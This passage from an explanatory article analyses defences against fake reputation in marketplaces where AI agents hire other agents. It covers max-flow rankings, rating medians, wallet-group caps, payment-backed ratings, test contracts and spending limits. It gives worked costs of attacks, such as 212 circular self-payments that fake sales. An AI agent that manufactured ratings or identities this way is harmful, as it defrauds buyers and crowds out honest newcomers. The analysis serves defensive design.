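Strict maximum flow loses most of the ranking's quality, because 78 per cent of buyers have several sellers tied on the same score. Pooled allowances predict buyers' choices almost as well as the ordinary recommendation method in the third row, but make it 23 times as expensive for an attacker to reach first place. The increase is smaller for an attacker who only wants a place in the top 25, and a hiring agent that compares several candidates might well look that far down the list.

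The $8,259 is 20 per cent of what the 813 buyers in the test had spent over 90 days, but only about $10 per buyer. For $291, an attacker could rank first with the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612. The attack would be profitable if that buyer then lost more than $291 to the attacker. The true cost may be even lower, because the attacker receives real services that it may be able to use or resell.

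The 813 buyers are also unusual. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, they were the only ones who, in the next 30 days, paid an established seller they had never used. The test measures whether Anduin predicts their choice of seller, not whether the seller did good work. A payment record doesn't show whether the buyer was satisfied, so a seller that had cheated a hundred honest customers would gain a hundred links. The proof excludes this case by assuming that no honest buyer has ever paid the fraudulent seller. It also assumes that the fraudster controls none of the sellers the buyer already uses. If the fraudster controls one, it can invent customers for that seller by paying only the transaction fees.

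### Simpler repairs for public ratings

Trust graphs need a different kind of registry, or at least a different way of reading one. Xiong and colleagues propose, but have not tested, changes that would leave ERC-8004's public ratings in place.

They recommend a fixed range for each kind of rating, and a median or trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the extremes) instead of the plain average. This could stop a single absurd value from deciding the score, but many plausible ratings can distort the median more than the average. If an agent has 20 ratings of 70, it takes 40 ratings of 100 to raise the average to 90, but only 21 to raise the median to 100. Submitting those 21 ratings costs about 6 cents at the median fee on Base.

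A cap on each reviewer's influence does little against an operator with many wallets, so Xiong and colleagues also suggest a cap for each group of wallets with a common funder. The 20 wallets behind most of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain would then have counted as one reviewer. But an exchange's honest customers can share a funder too. If the cap applies to them, an attacker who funds wallets from the same exchange can use up most of the group's share, leaving the honest customers with little influence. Exempting exchanges would let the attacker avoid the group cap by funding wallets through one.

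Requiring each rating to cite a payment restricts ratings to customers, but the test is much weaker when the customer and the agent belong to the same operator. Suppose the operator of the contract reviewer has $400. It pays its own reviewer for a job, leaves a perfect rating, moves the money to another of its wallets and repeats this 212 times. The ledger then shows $84,800 in sales and 212 satisfied, paying clients. At 1.7 cents per payment, the average fee Ramji and colleagues use, the operator has spent less than $8 in fees.

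Something similar happened on eBay, where feedback comes from people who took part in a sale. Post and colleagues counted 350 auctions that openly sold positive feedback for 1 to 99 cents. They also cite a user who set up 260 accounts, invented positive feedback and stole more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people.

A marketplace could make it more expensive for sellers to pay themselves by taking a commission on each payment. At 2 per cent, the 212 fake sales would cost $1,696, but every honest seller would pay the commission too. A hiring agent could also count only payments that connect to its own past purchases, as Anduin does. Requiring a payment is still worthwhile as a first filter, because it removes ratings that have no payment behind them.

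Xiong and colleagues' last proposal is to make influence cost more the more it can change. They suggest weighting ratings by the payments behind them or requiring reviewers to post a stake, which they would lose if somebody successfully disputed the rating. Circular payments exploit weighting by payments, and in Anduin's test this ranking was the cheapest to manipulate. A stake is harder to fake but might deter honest reviewers more than fraudsters. An honest client has little reason to lock up money for a review because they gain almost nothing from writing it, while a fraudster expects to profit.

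### Test tasks and spending limits

A buyer can also rely on its own tests, such as sample contracts with known traps. Suppose a good contract reviewer finds the trap in 92 per cent of them and a poor one in 55 per cent. If the buyer sends five samples and requires the reviewer to find all five traps, a poor reviewer passes about 5 per cent of the time, but a good one passes only 66 per cent of the time. Allowing one mistake raises the good reviewer's pass rate to 95 per cent and the poor reviewer's to 26 per cent.

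Invented identities can't change the result of a single test, but they can lower the chance that an agent that passes is good. If half the candidates are good, an agent that gets all five samples right has about a 93 per cent chance of being good. If an operator floods the registry with poor reviewers until only one candidate in ten is good, that chance falls to 59 per cent. The buyer should also use new samples each time, because an operator with many agents can share the questions among them.

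At $400 a review, five samples cost $2,000, so they make sense only for a buyer with a lot of work to give out. Passing is also weak evidence of how the reviewer will perform next month, as Mittal points out, because the operator can change the model without changing the listing. Mixing occasional samples with real contracts would reveal a decline, provided the reviewer can't tell which are tests. But small samples can't show what the reviewer will do when a large theft becomes possible.

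The buyer needs a spending limit that covers all unproven agents together. If the planning agent may spend up to $100 on each new agent, an operator with a thousand agents can take $100,000. If it may spend $500 a month on new agents in total, the operator can take at most $500 a month, however many agents it runs. This is the simplest form of maximum flow, with a single link from the buyer to all unproven agents. It requires no registry or blockchain, only a running total that the planning agent can't alter. Money spent on jobs whose faults nobody has noticed also keeps counting toward this limit, but not toward AgentValve's.

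A spending limit caps only the price of a job. The firm that signed the bad supplier contract lost $400 on the review but took on unlimited liability. To limit that liability, it would have to restrict what it does on an unproven reviewer's advice, for example by letting the planning agent approve only contracts with a liability cap and sending the rest to a lawyer. A confidential document is harder to protect, because the disclosure can't be undone once a dishonest agent has a copy.

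### What the limits cost honest newcomers

All these measures also hold back honest newcomers, as Friedman and Resnick's argument about easily replaced names would predict. The measures differ in how a newcomer can get started and who pays for it.

Anduin leaves a new seller unrated until a customer connected to the buyer has paid that seller, so the seller has to find its first customers some other way. New buyers see no ratings, and Ramji and colleagues suggest that they start with a list of approved sellers. This would give whoever keeps the list some of the power that an open market is meant to avoid.

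AgentValve lets newcomers pay a fee to take jobs worth up to that amount. A student with a good contract-review agent could pay $20, take jobs worth up to $20 and build up links from satisfied clients. To accept a $400 job on the first day, the student would have to pay $400, which is everything the job pays. This rule also makes new identities unprofitable for fraudsters, so lowering the fee for newcomers would make fraud cheaper too.

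Payment-backed public ratings may most disadvantage honest newcomers, who start with no sales, while dishonest ones can manufacture 212 in an afternoon. Hiding agents with few ratings would increase that disadvantage. It would also hide most of the market on Ethereum, where the average rated agent has two ratings.

The buyer's own tests and limits are easier on newcomers because they don't require a history. A good reviewer can pass a test on five sample contracts on its first day, and a monthly allowance for strangers gives somebody a first job. The allowance protects the buyer's money, but it doesn't stop fakes from crowding out newcomers. If the buyer picks at random from the student's agent and one operator's thousand fakes, the student has about one chance in a thousand. If a credential limited each person to one agent in the queue, and the operator hadn't rented anyone else's credential,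 the student's chance would be one in two.
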